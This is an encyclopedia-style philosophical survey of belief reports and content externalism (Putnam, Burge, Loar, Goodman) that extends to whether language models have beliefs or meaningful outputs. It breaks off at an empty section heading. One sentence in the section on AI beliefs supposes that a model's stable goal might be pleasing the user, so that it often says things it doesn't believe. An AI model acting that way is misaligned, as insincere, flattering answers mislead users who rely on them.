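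(Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₂ can't be an exact copy of Oscar₁. Another of Putnam's examples largely avoids this problem. On his second Twin Earth, people make their pots from molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and only a metallurgist could tell the difference.)

Putnam's conclusion that "'meanings' just ain't in the head" is about words. He says that the two Oscars are in the same psychological state, and uses this to argue that such states don't determine what a word applies to. We need a belief report to reach a conclusion about thoughts. Oscar₁ believes that water quenches thirst. We can't say this of Oscar₂, who has never come across any water, so by Mismatch their beliefs differ in content.

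In *Other Bodies*, Tyler Burge extends Putnam's Twin Earth example to mental states, arguing that which mental states a person has depends partly on his physical environment. According to a review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his work shows that Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head is misleading. The twins' thoughts differ, so meanings are in the head, but things outside the head help determine which meanings they are.

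### A patient and his community

The most influential example comes from Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*. It concerns a man whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bert, and it has three steps:

1. Bert has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Bert gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.
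2. Now suppose that Bert had lived exactly the same life, with the same physical history and the same pains, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints.
3. In that community, no report that used our word "arthritis" would be true of Bert. The word he had learned would not mean arthritis, and he would have no other word for it. So his thoughts would have had different contents, although nothing inside him would have been different.

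The third step uses Mismatch to infer a difference in content from the failure of the reports. The argument also assumes that in the first step Bert *literally* believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. If he doesn't, the two situations may not differ in what he believes about his thigh.

Bert's case doesn't require an imaginary planet, and the same argument seems to apply to any word that a person can partly misunderstand. Burge later described someone who fully understands the word "sofa" but comes to suspect that sofas are works of art, so the argument may not require misunderstanding either. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that Bert's case shows that every attribution of content depends on facts about the person's community, or that all general terms work like "water".

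Even if Burge is right about contents, it does not follow that beliefs are outside the head, as externalists sometimes say they are. David (2002), in *Content Essentialism*, asks us to suppose that believing that snow is white consists in having an inner sentence that means that snow is white. The believer's surroundings might help determine what the sentence means, even though only the brain determines which sentence is there. The same belief could then have had a different content, just as Mary's husband would have been the same man if he had never married her. To rule this out, one needs the further premise that a particular belief could not have had any other content. David notes that Burge accepts this premise and uses it to argue that beliefs are not brain states.

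### Thoughts that need their objects

Gareth Evans and John McDowell defended a kind of externalism about thoughts directed at particular things. Suppose Ana sees a duck and thinks "That one is asleep". On their view, her thought has a Fregean sense, but that sense would not exist without the duck. If she were hallucinating, it would only seem to her that she was having such a thought. Because they accept Fregean senses, they can still say that Ana thinks of one man in two ways.

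Ludwig criticizes arguments for this view for relying on that-clauses. His example is the report "Bob believes that that is an apple." The second "that" contributes only the apple to what the reporter says. If the that-clause gives the content of Bob's belief, then the apple is part of that content, and Bob could not have had the belief without the apple.

Ludwig replies that the reporter's intentions settle what "that" refers to but leave open how Bob picks out the apple. Bob may see it in a mirror, or may have felt something round at the bottom of his bag. The reporter can use the same sentence in either case, because we often want to know what someone thinks about a thing and don't care how he identifies it. *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999) has a similar example, in which someone believes that Leonard Cohen's raincoat is blue and a reporter truly says that he believes that *this* is blue.

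Ludwig has a good objection to inferring the nature of Bob's thought from the word "that", but it isn't clear that Evans made this inference. In a passage that Openshaw quotes, Evans says that we can sensibly describe someone as believing something about a person largely because of what the believer is disposed to say. He adds that this leaves open whether the believer can have thoughts about that person in the sense that interests him. Evans's requirement was about what a thinker must know to have such thoughts, and Bob's case does not bear on it.

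The example also doesn't undermine Bert's case. Ludwig says he could treat general terms similarly, but he doesn't do so in that paper. A reporter who says that Bert fears he has arthritis doesn't seem to be just pointing at a disease. Even if arthritis is the disease that ended the reporter's career as a pianist, we can't say that Bert fears he has the disease that ended the reporter's career, at least when we want to capture how he thinks of it. Burge is interested in reports that use a word in this stricter way, which philosophers call *oblique*. So an externalist can give up Mismatch for words like "that" and keep it for oblique uses of words like "arthritis".

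### One report, two beliefs

The philosopher Brian Loar challenged the principle even for oblique uses. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he says that the psychological content of a thought is a matter of how the thinker conceives of things. When we try to understand another person, we want to know how her thoughts represent things *to her*. Loar argued in 1988 that a that-clause does not capture this.

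Kripke's Pierre doesn't know that Londres is London. He has always accepted the French sentence that says Londres is pretty, but not the English sentence "London is pretty." Suppose his part of London improves and he comes to accept the English sentence too. He has surely acquired a new belief, which leads him to new conclusions about where to take his visitors. But "Pierre believes that London is pretty" would be a true report of either belief.

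In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt describes a similar example from Loar that doesn't involve names. Paul wrongly thinks that two different kinds of animal share the name "cat". Nobody else knows this, so when he says "I like cats", people report him as liking cats, in the ordinary sense of the word. He might even have one belief that we would report as "Paul believes that cats have tails" and another that we would report as "Paul believes that cats don't have tails". He would not be irrational, because the two beliefs play separate parts in his thinking. Loar concludes that beliefs have two kinds of content. That-clauses capture *social* content, which depends on what words mean in the community, but only *psychological* content explains what Paul does.

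Paul is a counterexample to Match, but Burge's argument depends on Mismatch, which could hold even if Match fails. A thermometer that shows only whole degrees may give the same reading at two different temperatures, but if its readings differ, the temperatures must differ too. An externalist could treat that-clauses the same way, as too coarse to distinguish Paul's two beliefs but reliable when they distinguish Bert's beliefs in the two communities.

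Loar reasonably replies that we count Paul as having two beliefs because they play different parts in his reasoning. By the same standard, Bert's belief about his thigh is the same in both communities, since it leads him to the same worries and visit to the doctor. The that-clauses differ only because the doctors use a word differently. This reply assumes that we should classify beliefs by the part they play in a person's thinking. An externalist may deny that, but she can no longer treat the wording of belief reports as decisive.

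### An internalist's complaint about Loar

Pitt agrees with Loar that how a person conceives things depends only on that person, but thinks Loar was wrong to allow a second, social content. Suppose Paul thinks that one of the animals he calls "cats" is an amphibian, a giant salamander that looks like a cat. He sees an animal in the next garden and mutters "There's that cat again", meaning the salamander. His aunt Lydia overhears him and says that Paul believes there is a cat in the garden. If her report is literally true, then Paul's one belief has the social content that a feline mammal is there and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there. Pitt finds it implausible that one belief could have two contradictory contents, and people misuse words so often that such beliefs would be common.

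Loar can answer that Paul doesn't accept both contents. Only the psychological one guides his reasoning, and the social one records how his community classifies his belief. A contradiction between the two would threaten Paul's rationality no more than a mistake in his medical records would. But this makes it less clear why we should call social content a content of Paul's belief, which is Pitt's broader point.

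Pitt also attacks the evidence for social content. Burge relies on how natural it is to describe people's beliefs with the words they misuse, as when he says of himself, "I used to believe that a fortnight is a period of ten days." Pitt replies that a report can be natural without being literally true. His example is Marge, who says that you can judge a diamond by how many faucets it has. It is natural to report, with a smile, that Marge believes that good diamonds have a lot of faucets. But on reflection, nobody thinks she believes that diamonds have plumbing. She was thinking of facets and used the wrong word.

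This is a fair point about naturalness, but Marge and Bert differ in a way that favours Burge. Once someone explains the word to her, Marge can say what she meant all along, and her opinion about diamonds stays the same. When the doctor corrects Bert, Bert accepts that he was wrong about his thigh and doesn't say that he meant some other disease. Pitt also argues, in Bert's case, that we should avoid attributing incoherent beliefs to people, and by the reporter's definition it is incoherent to suppose that arthritis could be in a thigh. But people do sometimes believe things that a definition rules out, and Bert reacts as we would expect if he had.

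Pitt rejects Loar's claim that that-clauses cannot express psychological content. If a person conceives of something in a certain way, she has a proposition in mind, and she could in principle report that she believes it. People who report beliefs are usually less precise because they only want to know what someone is likely to do and which things they are likely to do it to. On this view, that-clauses can reveal what a person thinks, but we can't tell that a report does so just because it is acceptable.

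### Can reports tell us who is thinking about whom?

The same issue arises in the debate about singular thoughts, which are directly about a particular thing rather than whatever fits some description. Philosophers have traditionally said that such thoughts require acquaintance, a real cognitive link to the thing. In *The Reference Book* (2012), John Hawthorne and David Manley used belief reports to argue for liberalism, the view that no special link is necessary.

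In one of the cases in Goodman's *Do Acquaintance Theorists Have an Attitude Problem?*, Gilbert comes home to find that someone has burgled him, and he sees footprints leading to the fire escape. You know that the burglar was Gabby, and you warn her: "Gilbert knows that you got in by the fire escape." This seems true, even if you add that he hasn't yet worked out who did it. If the report reveals that Gilbert has a thought about Gabby in particular, and such thoughts require acquaintance, then acquaintance would have to include seeing someone's footprints.

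Openshaw has a case without even footprints. The Queen asks an assistant, M, to give a medal to the best spy on one of six continents. M rolls a die, which picks out Asia, and finds from secret records that the best spy there is Bond. The Queen learns only that M has chosen someone. At the ceremony, which the Queen does not attend, M says "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." This also seems true. Openshaw uses such cases to show that three attractive claims conflict:

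1. If a that-clause contains a name for a thing, the report is true only if the believer believes a singular content about that thing.
2. Anyone who believes a singular content about a thing has a singular thought about it.
3. Nobody can have a singular thought about a thing without being acquainted with it.

Liberals give up the third claim. Goodman objects that they can then no longer distinguish singular thoughts from descriptive ones. The Queen is thinking of whoever M has chosen, and if that counts as a singular thought about Bond, it is hard to see what a descriptive thought about him would be. Traditionalists do no better if they keep broadening "acquaintance" to fit every true report, because the cases it covers end up having nothing in common.

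Goodman blames an assumption that both sides share, that a report is true if and only if the believer's mental state has the content of the that-clause. She supports her diagnosis with two reports about Jack, who trusts a dishonest mechanic. Someone who has discovered the fraud may say "Jack thinks the liar who fixed my car is honest." We can't take "liar" to be part of what Jack thinks, so we understand the report as relating him to the mechanic himself. Someone who still trusts the mechanic will say "Jack thinks the mechanic at 57th and Ellis is honest", and we can take this description to be Jack's own. Both speakers are reporting the same belief, and it would be odd if the speaker's opinion of the mechanic decided whether Jack's thought was singular.

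Goodman concludes that "believes" stands for different relations in different conversations, some of them quite loose. We report speech in the same way. If François says that chartreuse is Maria's favourite colour, I can point to a chartreuse dress and tell someone who doesn't know the word, "François said that the colour of that dress is Maria's favourite." No one would infer from this that "chartreuse" means "the colour of that dress".

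Openshaw develops a similar idea and gives up the second claim for everyday conversations. Like Richard, he compares a that-clause with the believer's mental representations, but allows them to match even when their contents differ. For example, if Lisa judges that a picture frame is about 30 centimetres long, we can usually say that she thinks it is about 12 inches long, though these are slightly different lengths. He thinks the second claim does hold in discussions about the mind, where speakers use "believes" more strictly.

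The Queen's case can also be turned against Mismatch. Suppose there were a second Queen, exactly like the first on the inside, whose assistant rolled a different number and chose a spy in Africa. The report that she believes that Bond is a hero would be false. But it is hard to believe that a die roll in another room makes the two Queens' thoughts differ in content. An externalist can reply that M's report is *de re* and that reports about arthritis are not, but then needs some reason, besides the reports themselves, to think that Bert's surroundings affect his thoughts more deeply than the die affects the Queen's.

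One can reject the principle and remain an externalist, so rejecting it gives internalists only limited support. Goodman and Openshaw loosen the connection between reports and thoughts in order to defend the idea that singular thoughts require acquaintance, and Openshaw holds that such thoughts depend on the existence of their objects.

### What each side has to explain

Internalists have trouble explaining how people who understand a word differently can agree or disagree. When Bert's doctor says that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, she seems to deny what Bert believes. But if his own understanding of "arthritis" determined what he was thinking, and he took the word to cover pains like the one in his thigh, then his belief was true and the doctor was talking about something else. An internalist can say that Bert was thinking of *the disease that doctors around here call "arthritis"*.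 This content could be the same in both communities and still have different truth conditions, as "the cup in front of me" does when Ana and her distant double think it. The doctor would then be correcting him. But it is less plausible that a small child who believes that her grandmother has arthritis is thinking about what doctors call things.

Communication raises a related difficulty. Ludwig thinks people understand one another if they pick out the same thing, however they do it. But suppose Carla holds up a copy of *Animal Farm* and says "He was a policeman." Ana isn't looking, and assumes Carla means the man in her book about Burma. She has picked out the right man, George Orwell, but missed what Carla was telling her. If understanding also requires a similar way of thinking of him, the internalist has to say how similar it must be, which brings back the variance problem.

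Externalists have to explain why Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, apparently for the same reason, even though on the externalist view they have different beliefs about what is in it. *Content and Psychological Explanation* argues that such differences matter because beliefs with different contents tend to have different causes and effects in the environment. Oscar₁'s belief, for instance, usually leads him to drink water, and his twin's doesn't. This helps explain why Oscar₁ ends up with water. But to explain why both men reach out in the same way, an externalist has to find something else they share, such as the belief that the glass contains a clear liquid that is good to drink.

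Self-knowledge is harder for externalists to explain when a person's surroundings change. Suppose someone moves Oscar₁ to Twin Earth in his sleep. Many externalists would say that after enough years of drinking and discussing XYZ, he thinks about XYZ when he says "water". Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that slow switches like this create a conflict between Burge's account of content and what we ordinarily believe about self-knowledge, and that an externalism based on Wittgenstein's later work can avoid it. Burge can still say that Oscar₁ always knows what he is thinking *now*. But Oscar₁ may also remember that the water in his childhood lake was cold, and conclude that he once swam in the same liquid that is now in his glass. If his memory is still about H₂O, he has confused two liquids, and he could not discover this by reflecting on his own thoughts.

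## Whether an AI system has anything for a belief report to describe

Nobody doubts that Ana, Bert and Oscar₁ have beliefs, though philosophers disagree about which ones. People also attribute beliefs to software. After reading a chatbot's answer, someone might say "It believes that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*." It is an open question whether the chatbot has any belief for this report to describe and, if it does, what gives that belief its content.

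A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes how such models work. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes the embeddings through many layers, and in each layer a step called self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each embedding, so the numbers for "bank" differ between a text about rivers and one about money. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that control these calculations, first to improve its predictions of existing text and then, usually, to make it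 give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. A finished model therefore has two kinds of internal state: weights, which stay the same across conversations, and activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text.

### Internal states that stand for things

Goldstein and Levinstein's hypothesis is that a model's activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation:

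- The states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- They affect what the system does.
- They interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- The relations among them mirror the relations among the things they represent, as on a map.
- Something like evolution selected them for carrying that information.

They argue that language models meet all five, relying largely on experiments in which researchers read or alter a model's activations.

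On this view, a state gets its content partly from its role inside the model. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that structure alone doesn't settle what a state is about, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations. An unlabeled map, for example, might fit two islands of the same shape. Something else has to connect the states to one set of things.

A model's internal states might represent things in the world through causal connections to them. A model trained only on text has never encountered a cat, but cats caused people to write about them, and that writing shaped the model. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why such a long causal chain should rule out representation. They add that a barometer's reading can represent a coming storm without either causing the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

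A state's function might also determine what it is about. A frog's visual states may be about flies because they helped its ancestors to catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, but it is less clear that this gives a model any function concerning the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on an artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing. The model could learn to predict that language very well, so learning to predict text does not seem enough to represent anything.

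Goldstein and Levinstein can accept this. They claim that keeping track of the world helps in predicting texts about the world, as some grasp of physics would help in predicting a physics textbook. If so, training could select for states that track physical facts, although it would not select for such states when the text has no subject matter.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that the later stage of training can also supply a function, since people may reward a model for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor step, which isn't what made the models impressive, should give their states content. But a minor change can give a thing a new function, as when someone starts using a branch as a walking stick.

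### From representing to believing

A map represents a coastline without believing anything. On most theories, a believer must also be disposed to act on what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have such dispositions.

Representationalists say that a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, say that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain what it does. On this view, a belief has whatever content the best interpretation assigns to it, and the system's internal states matter only through their effects on behaviour.

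A person who could do nothing except type would still have beliefs, so a language model isn't ruled out from having them just because it can act only by producing text. Many models also now work as agents with tools such as code editors and web browsers. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes a program, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that the agent believes there is a mistake in a certain file and wants to fix it.

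Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: an agent gets its goals from the user, it may begin each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The first is not very troubling, because an employee can want to finish a task her manager chose.

They think the most serious threat is instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. A report that begins "ChatGPT believes" would then be incomplete unless it specified the conversation. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. We then couldn't use Kripke's disquotational principle to find out what it believes, because the principle applies only to sincere assent.

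### Beliefs written in English

Agents that keep written records may be a clearer case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each inhabitant has a "memory stream", a file of English sentences about what it has observed. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which determines what the inhabitant does. One inhabitant, which began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like.

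Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for an agent's belief that p is a declarative sentence in its memory stream whose content is p. They apply three requirements from Jerry Fodor: beliefs must be capable of being true or false, and desires of being satisfied or unsatisfied; both must have causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. They think the sentences in the memory stream meet all three, and conclude that the agents' language of thought is English.

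The file can't contain everything such an agent believes, if it believes anything. An inhabitant might plan a trip to the French capital and head for Paris even though its file never mentions the city. That information would come from the weights of the language model, so for many beliefs we still have to ask what the model's internal states represent.

For sentences in the file, the proposal's account of content is simple: the agent believes what the sentence means in English. But the language model wrote most of these sentences, and if its outputs have no meaning, neither do the beliefs that supposedly consist of them.

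### Where the words get their reference

We can ask whether a model's words mean anything without first deciding whether it has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who doesn't know French and reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. She has beliefs, but that doesn't settle whether the sentences mean anything when she says them.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes two ways the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Some ants might happen to form that pattern in the sand, or Luke, a logic student, might put the words in a text message after reading a very short and mistaken article about Peano. (Gödel proved it.) The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Although Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, his word refers to Peano because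 of its history among the people he got it from.

Suppose someone trains a language model on the same article. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that receiving only strings of symbols doesn't prevent the model from referring to Peano, because the strings have a history of use that leads back to him. In their view, this history can fix what the strings refer to whether or not the model has access to it.

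They conclude that if the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to him, but they have no decisive argument that it belongs. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates with other people only through text on a screen. Most of us would say that he has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to perceive things to talk about them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who sends messages like "Get me out of here!", and we may count him as a member partly because we take him to want something.

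Grindrod uses two other theories of language to reach a similar result. According to Gareth Evans, a community's use of a name depends on *producers*, who can recognise the name's bearer and add new information about it. *Consumers* rely on what producers have contributed, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans also required speakers who use a name to intend to take part in the practice of using it, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

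Ruth Millikan, who proposed the other theory, holds that people keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and that a particular utterance of it gets its meaning from this history. The ants' pattern only looks like a copy of a word. A simple program that chose each word based only on the one before would reproduce real words, but for reasons that had little to do with what people use them for. Grindrod thinks a large model is different because it has become sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word.

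Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend an externalist account in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They propose that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of some information the system received in training. This principle would need extending to cover people who are absent from the training data but whom a user mentions in conversation.

On all these accounts, what a model's words are about depends mainly on how people have used those words. It doesn't follow that the model believes what it says. Luke's message would be about Peano even if he were lying, and Grindrod himself doubts that the internal states of language models have content.

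### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the history of words is not enough:

1. Someone's words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if she produces them with suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Most of us would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. They then generalise. Any string of sounds or letters could have any meaning in some possible language, so something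 about the speaker must determine which conventions she is following.

The intentions they have in mind need not be conscious, and a child can have them. On their account, a speaker has implicit beliefs about what words mean if she has internal states that correspond to the words and track their meanings. She has an implicit intention to say that p if her thought that p explains what she says.

They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack such states. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units of language. The same kind of model can process proteins or brain scans, so it has no indication that its input is language. A language model learns only to predict tokens. It encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

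The last claim is true only of the embeddings a model starts with, before self-attention adjusts them. When a model outputs "bat" after a question about flying mammals, its activations differ from those it would have after a question about cricket. This difference may not amount to an intention. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, having implicit beliefs about meaning depends on having the right kind of internal states, and we can't tell whether a model has them just from the fact that it learned to predict tokens.

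Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a better point against relying on history alone. Kripke thought that when you learn a name from someone, you must intend to use it for the same thing they do. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need an implicit intention to use words as their community does, and they leave open whether language models have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention would not settle which kind of bat Sita meant.

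Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can determine what a word referred to. This would work for many chatbot conversations. But if Sita's listeners go on talking about cricket, the proposal seems to imply that she was talking about a cricket bat after all.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that the outputs of models have derived meaning, much as a photocopy of a book does. They think the outputs have this meaning because models are sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if people spoke a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings, a model trained on their writing would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. This need not worry an externalist, because Putnam's two Oscars are also alike on the inside, and Putnam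 concluded that their words differ in meaning, not that they have none.

If the outputs are meaningless, we still have to explain how people can learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot outputs "a bat is a mammal", readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that interpretation is relevant and likely to teach them something. If someone then reports that the chatbot believes bats are mammals, the content of the supposed belief comes from the reader's interpretation.

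### Is it a matter of convention what counts as a symbol?

It may seem safer to identify a system's beliefs by its internal symbols and ask afterwards what they mean. Ludwig argues in his 1993 paper that we can't identify thoughts in this way, citing work by the American philosopher John Searle. By a syntactic type, he means a type of symbol or expression, identified without reference to its meaning. His argument is roughly this:

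1. It is a matter of convention whether a physical state belongs to a certain syntactic type.
2. People can impose such types on physical states only if they already have thoughts.
3. So we can't first identify thoughts by their syntactic type and then give them contents.

A simple electronic circuit illustrates the first step:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
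| low voltage | high voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | high voltage | high voltage |

A circuit that outputs high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true" and low voltage for "false". If we reverse the convention, the same circuit computes "or". Nothing in the circuit makes one of these descriptions the right one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar example to argue that a model could follow the logical rules for "and" without meaning *and* by it, since a system of lights or switches could have the same structure.

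Ludwig's argument is about human thought, so applying it to AI is an inference. If it is sound, being a symbol of a certain type isn't enough to make a computer's state a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal seems the most vulnerable to this argument. An agent's memory stream is physically a pattern of electric charges. It counts as a series of English sentences because of the conventions of English and conventions about which patterns stand for which letters.

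Computationalists, who think that thinking is a kind of computation, can reply that the circuit's output is high only when both inputs are high, whatever anyone takes the voltages to stand for. We can therefore classify a system's states by their causes and effects rather than by convention. The charges in a memory stream also have their effects whatever we call them, so a different pattern of charges would lead the agent to make a different plan.

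One might object that this makes too many things count as computers. A brick wall contains so many moving particles that some sequence of its states could probably be matched to the steps of any program. The usual answer is that a computer must also be disposed to respond to other inputs as the program specifies, and there is no reason to expect this of the wall.

Ludwig could accept much of this reply, because he allows that a physical structure resembling a language may underlie thought. He denies only that the structure's syntax identifies our thoughts. The reply also leaves the question of content open, since the circuit's causal pattern fits both "and" and "or". To say what a state means, a computationalist has to add something else, such as the system's history or its connections with its surroundings.

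### Belief as a matter of surface dispositions

The question would be easier if believing didn't depend on any particular kind of internal state, and Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief* that it doesn't. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste if she buys a pair. Believing is like being an extravert in this respect. Something in the brain presumably explains an extravert's behaviour, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever produced them. On this view, a belief's content depends on the overall pattern of dispositions, which ordinary people can recognise well enough.

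His main argument is that we attribute beliefs because we want to know how people will act, what they will feel and what conclusions they will draw. Suppose some people have these dispositions because of a very different internal structure, and we use a new word, "schmelieve", for their state. We would soon need a third word for what believing and schmelieving have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks this word would be the most useful of the three.

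Because dispositions to have conscious experiences are part of the pattern, a system with no experiences is at best a borderline believer on his view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini question this requirement. They say that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel avoids the issue for AI systems by introducing *belief\**, which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model believes\* that P if:

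- it consistently outputs P, or text with a similar content, when someone asks about P,
- it often does so when P is relevant to another question,
- it rarely outputs text that denies P or professes ignorance about it,
- it commonly draws simple conclusions from P and its other beliefs\*, and
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then cobalt at the end of the same reply. He concluded that such models probably had no belief\* about this, though he thought they might believe\* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models need their own tests, which can use the same criteria.

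He expects people to find this way of talking too convenient to avoid. If someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room and the robot returns to the old drawer, we will naturally say that it thinks the pills are still there. People will forget the asterisk, and eventually the word "believe" may change its meaning.

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko also thinks we could usefully revise the concept of belief, but he disagrees about what the present concept is. As Schwitzgebel reports his view, ordinary people think of beliefs as stored internal states that cause behaviour. If there are no such states, the present concept is misleading, although belief reports can still be true and useful. Schwitzgebel replies that everyday thinking about belief has both deep and superficial strands. We say that people act *because* of what they believe, but we also say that a glass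 broke because it was fragile, and fragility is only a disposition.

Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing, but his disagreement with Schwitzgebel affects what it means to say that a chatbot believes something. If Posłajko is right, then as people now use the word "believes", the speaker is making a claim about the chatbot's internal states, which could be false however well the chatbot answers questions. On Schwitzgebel's view, the speaker need not be making any such claim.

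Cappelen and Dever don't think we need to qualify reports of what AI systems believe. In a dialogue in *Making AI Intelligible*, a sceptic says that he doesn't care whether a self-driving car *knows* that there is a pedestrian ahead, so long as it changes course. He admits that he could say the same of a human driver, and the philosopher replies that talk about content is then no more dispensable for AI systems than for people. In a 2025 book, Cappelen and Dever go further and defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue for this directly from ChatGPT's ability to answer questions and make suggestions.

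Two replies to Cappelen and Dever appeared in 2026. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* objects that we know how ChatGPT works, and that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what its communicative intentions could be. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues discuss Cappelen and Dever's comparison with ELIZA, an early chatbot that gave some users the impression that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever say this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that even a perfectly consistent conversation would not show that the impression is correct, since better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

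This reply has less force against Schwitzgebel, who counts stable and consistent performance as part of what believing\* *is*, not just as evidence for it. But his criteria require a model to output P "or text strings of similar content", so he assumes that the text has content. If that content comes from the history of the words, even believing\* depends on more than the model's dispositions. If it comes from readers, what a model believes\* depends partly on how they choose to interpret it.

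## Which belief an AI system has

If language models have beliefs, we can ask which ones they have, as we did about Ana. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* but no when asked whether Eric Blair did, however the questions are worded. (A large current model probably wouldn't make this mistake, because so many texts mention that Orwell was Blair, but the example would also work with a more obscure pen name.) Does the model believe that Blair wrote *Animal Farm*?

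### What each position implies

Most of the positions below are about people, so the verdicts are inferences from them.

| Position | Does the model believe that Blair wrote it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frege's senses | No | The that-clause refers to a thought that the model rejects. |
| Kaplan's sketch of belief reports | Yes | The model accepts the sentence with "Orwell", which has the same content, and the report doesn't specify a character. |
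| Crimmins and Perry's notions | Usually no | The name "Blair" shows that the reporter means the representation linked to that name. If any representation will do, the answer is yes. |
| Chalmers's two intensions | Usually no | The model's belief is about the right man, but its primary intension doesn't suit the name "Blair". |
| Salmon's guises | Yes, but the report misleads | Agreeing to the proposition under one guise is enough. The model also believes that Blair did not write the book. |
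| Ludwig's implicature account | Yes, but the report misleads | The name contributes only the man. The report relates the belief to him without giving its content. |
| McKinsey's theory | Yes | "Eric Blair" is an ordinary name, so the report is *de re*. |
| Sentences in an agent's memory (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | Unsettled | If the file contains only the sentence with "Orwell", we still have to ask whether the sentence with "Blair" has the same content. |
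| Schwitzgebel's belief\* | Probably no | The model denies the sentence with "Blair". If both sentences have one content, it affirms and denies that content, and has no clear belief\* about it. |

The verdict for Frege depends on the model attaching a definite sense to each name. But the model learned the names from many writers, who think of Orwell as a novelist, essayist, schoolmaster or friend, and nothing obviously makes one of these descriptions the model's own. The variance problem between speakers may therefore also arise within a single system.

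Salmon can answer yes without knowing how the model works, as long as the model believes something about Orwell. Crimmins and Perry's answer depends on whether the model has two representations of him, and its wrong answers don't settle that. It might have a single representation that the word "Blair" often fails to activate. Ben, who knows that Orwell is Blair, might also give the wrong answer late in a pub quiz. To find out whether the model has one representation or two, we need to know how models store what they learn.

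### Facts that work in one direction

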